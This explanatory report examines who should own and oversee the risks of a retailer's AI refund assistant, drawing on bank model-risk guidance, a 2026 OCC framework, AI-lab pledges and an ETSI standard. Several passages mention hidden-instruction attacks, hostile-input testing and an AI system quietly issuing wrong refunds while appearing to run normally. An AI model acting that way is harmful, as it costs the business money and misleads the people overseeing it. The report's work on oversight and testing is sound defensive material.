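A risk owner with real authority would address several of the failures in design review and testing. That person could accept a stated loss, set the highest acceptable failure rate before testing begins, and stop a launch or switch the assistant off. Naming someone is easy, but giving them this authority means other executives lose some control over their own products, and a cautious risk owner may delay features that would have caused no harm.

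SC Media's *The CISO Doesn't Own the Outcome* makes the best argument against relying on one executive. Product managers, developers and purchasing staff make many of the decisions that create security risks. If the CISO answers for all the results, those people can keep taking risks without being held accountable. Giving the CISO more power doesn't solve this, because the CISO still doesn't make most of the decisions.

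The article separates three things that companies often confuse:

- Accountability is having to answer for the result.
- Responsibility is doing the work.
- Authority is being able to commit resources or block an action.

It recommends giving each important decision to a named role, because a team or committee cannot be held to a deadline in the same way. Each product can still have one risk owner, provided that person actually controls the decisions they answer for. For example, the head of customer service might reasonably answer for the refund limit, but not for a flaw in the payment system's code.

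Some evidence suggests that clear ownership helps, but all of it is indirect. IANS and Artico Search found that CISOs at companies with clearly defined ownership are more often optimistic about AI risk. In Fastly's survey, 62% said shared responsibility improves response times, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement. Half of the companies that Fastly classes as "AI-first" lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others. The AI-first companies also took longer to recover from incidents, at 6.8 months compared with 3.9. Unclear accountability could have slowed their recovery, but their incidents may also have been harder to handle, since 44% of them said that AI was directly exploited in their latest incident, compared with 6% of the others.

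### How banks check their models

A bank might use a statistical model to estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their loans. A mistake in the model could lead to thousands of bad loans even if nobody attacks it. Application security was not designed to handle this kind of problem, but banks have long dealt with it through model risk management, in which people who did not build a model check it before and during use.

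The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC (2026). On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

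The central idea is "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need the expertise to understand the model, the independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to make others act. At the retailer, a data scientist who wrote the assistant's prompt has the expertise but isn't independent, while an application security engineer may be independent but lack the statistical knowledge. An outside consultant could have both expertise and independence and still achieve nothing if the product manager is free to ignore the report.

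The checks would suit the assistant fairly well. A bank normally validates a model before its first use. Reviewers examine the design and its assumptions, then compare the model's outputs with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. They keep monitoring the model afterwards because customers, products and market conditions change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

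The guidance also covers models a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but the bank should still learn what it can about the model and check its performance. The retailer likewise can't inspect its rented model, but it can compare the assistant's refund decisions with its own policy.

This comparison would help detect a slow decline. Suppose all of the assistant's mistakes are refunds that customers were not owed, and these rise from 20 a month to 60. If the assistant makes about 2,000 refunds a month, the share that are wrong rises from 1% to about 3%. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions of a model, a reviewer would need to check about 800 refunds from before the change and 800 from after it, roughly a tenth of the emails the reviewer would otherwise have to read. At two minutes each, 800 refunds would take about 27 hours. The reviewer would miss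 customers whom the assistant wrongly refused a refund, but those customers are more likely to complain.

### Whether the banking guidance covers generative AI

The Federal Reserve excludes generative AI and agents from the guidance now in force because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its existing risk management. The guidance still applies to other AI models, such as one that estimates a borrower's chance of default. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, but regulators may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

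Bankers welcomed the exclusion. Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, said the earlier guidance had created uncertainty about AI and harmed banks' ability to innovate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). He also said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is less favourable, saying the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agents, on their own.

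The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US government's new term for AI, but the OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The framework doesn't create new requirements for banks, and examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

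The OCC recommends matching controls to the consequences of failure and the system's freedom to act. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need closer supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers, based on seven factors, including whether an action can be reversed and how sensitive the data is. If the retailer were a bank, its assistant would probably be above the lowest tier, because it handles customer data and pays small refunds without approval. Raising the refund cap from $50 to $5,000 could move it up a tier even if the model stayed the same.

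In the framework, the OCC recognises that normal validation may not be enough for a model whose outputs vary. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC encourages tests for false answers, hostile inputs and different responses to similar prompts. It also warns that an AI system can run normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions. The retailer would face this problem if its assistant issued many wrong refunds that were all under the cap.

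A human approver doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The OCC says reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight.

The framework also covers changes by a vendor. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advises banks to review their contracts for terms on notice of changes, incident reporting and responsibility for errors. A bank that outsources a system generally remains accountable for managing its risks, even when the vendor has built its product on another company's model, which the bank may not know about.

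Independent checking mainly addresses weak testing and harm that occurs without an attacker. It takes more work than a council, because a second group has to understand a system it did not build, and it can delay a launch. It can also become a formality if reviewers check only that the documents exist. The regulators give no measurements of how much the checks reduce losses. Banks' long experience suggests the practice is workable, but mostly for models with narrower outputs than free text.

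### What the AI laboratories changed in 2026

Developers of leading AI models made several organisational changes after the incidents of 2026. In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This gave those areas more people, but reassigning engineers doesn't by itself change who can delay a release or stop a test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. These are people from outside organisations who would assess the company's work from within. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

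On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee would give directors a formal role in overseeing AI risk. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The three conditions for effective challenge are a useful test of these promises. Embedded evaluators may well have the expertise. Their independence will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish what they find. OpenAI, for example, could redact parts of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. The evaluators' standing will depend on whether the laboratory has to respond to their warnings. No published results yet show whether the pledges have reduced incidents.

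The retailer may benefit if these changes make the model it rents safer, but it still has to test the product it built. An evaluator at an AI laboratory will not know that the retailer's refund tool lacks a daily limit, or that its assistant gives customers the wrong deadline for returns.

### How the ETSI standard assigns duties

In its technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standards organisation ETSI instead assigns duties by role and leaves each organisation to decide which of its teams will carry them out. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, a system operator puts it into use, and a data custodian controls permissions for the data and protects its integrity. ETSI also considers end users and other people whom the system may affect.

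One organisation can have several roles. The retailer's vendor developed the model, but the retailer is also a developer, because it combined the model with a prompt and a refund tool. It is also the system operator, and the data custodian for its order records. It therefore can't assume, as many organisations in the 2020 interviews did, that security is the vendor's job.

The roles are particularly useful for testing and updates. Under the standard, developers should test what they release, and system operators should test a system before they deploy it, with the developer's help. A major update to the vendor's model counts as a new version, so both companies need to test again.

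Assigning duties by role lets a company reorganise its departments without rewriting its obligations. But the retailer still has to name a specific person to carry out the "system operator" duties. The standard covers cybersecurity, so it doesn't help much in deciding how many legitimate emails the assistant may misread.

### Who decides what about the refund assistant

The head of customer service would be a sensible risk owner for the refund assistant. Wrong refunds and saved staff time would both affect that person's budget, and customer service already deals with unhappy customers and dishonest claims. The CISO would be a worse choice, because they don't benefit when the assistant works well and might set the limits so low that it becomes useless.

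But the head of customer service also has a reason to launch too early. The retailer could agree the tests in advance and let the head of application security block any release that fails them. Only the chief operating officer could overrule a block, and would have to record the reason. Application security could then enforce the agreed standard without being responsible for every refund.

The table below assigns each decision to a role, using the distinction between making a decision and doing the work. The retailer should write the name of the current holder next to each role.

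| Decision | Who decides and answers for it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant may issue refunds, and the limits on each refund and each day | Head of customer service | Product manager estimates the savings, and a security engineer estimates the largest possible loss |
| Which data and tools the assistant can use | Head of application security | Developers and identity staff set the permissions |
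| The highest acceptable attack success rate | Head of customer service | Security engineers design the attacks, and a data scientist calculates the rate |
| The highest acceptable rate of wrong refunds and wrong answers | Head of customer service | Data scientist draws the sample, and experienced support staff judge each case |
| Whether a release has passed the agreed tests | Head of application security | Security engineers and the data scientist run the tests |
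| Whether to adopt a new version of the vendor's model | Product manager | Developers repeat the tests on both versions |
| What notice and access the vendor must provide | Head of procurement | Legal staff negotiate the contract |
| Whether to stop the assistant in an emergency | Duty manager in customer service | Security engineer on call can also stop it without waiting for permission |
| When to restart it | Head of customer service, once application security confirms that any attack has been contained | Developers make and test the changes |
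| How to rate and close a report of an attack | Head of application security | Security engineers reproduce the attack and measure its success rate |
| How to correct a wrong answer and compensate customers | Customer service quality manager | Support staff search the logs for other customers who received it |
| Whether these controls are working | Head of internal audit | A reviewer who did not build or test the assistant |

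Under this arrangement, someone is responsible for the cases that are hard to assign. A researcher's report of a hidden instruction goes to application security, even if the attack works only once in 50 attempts. A customer's screenshot of a wrong returns policy goes to the quality manager, who can look for similar errors. If the vendor changes its model and wrong refunds slowly increase, the data scientist's regular sample should reveal the increase. The head of customer service can then lower the refund cap while the product manager asks the vendor for the old version.

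A small retailer may not have a different person for each of the seven roles that make these decisions. One person could be both product manager and head of customer service, and the only security engineer might also run the tests. The independent review is harder to combine with other jobs, because the reviewer must not check their own work. The retailer could pay an outsider to do the review once a year and after any major change, and report directly to the chief executive.
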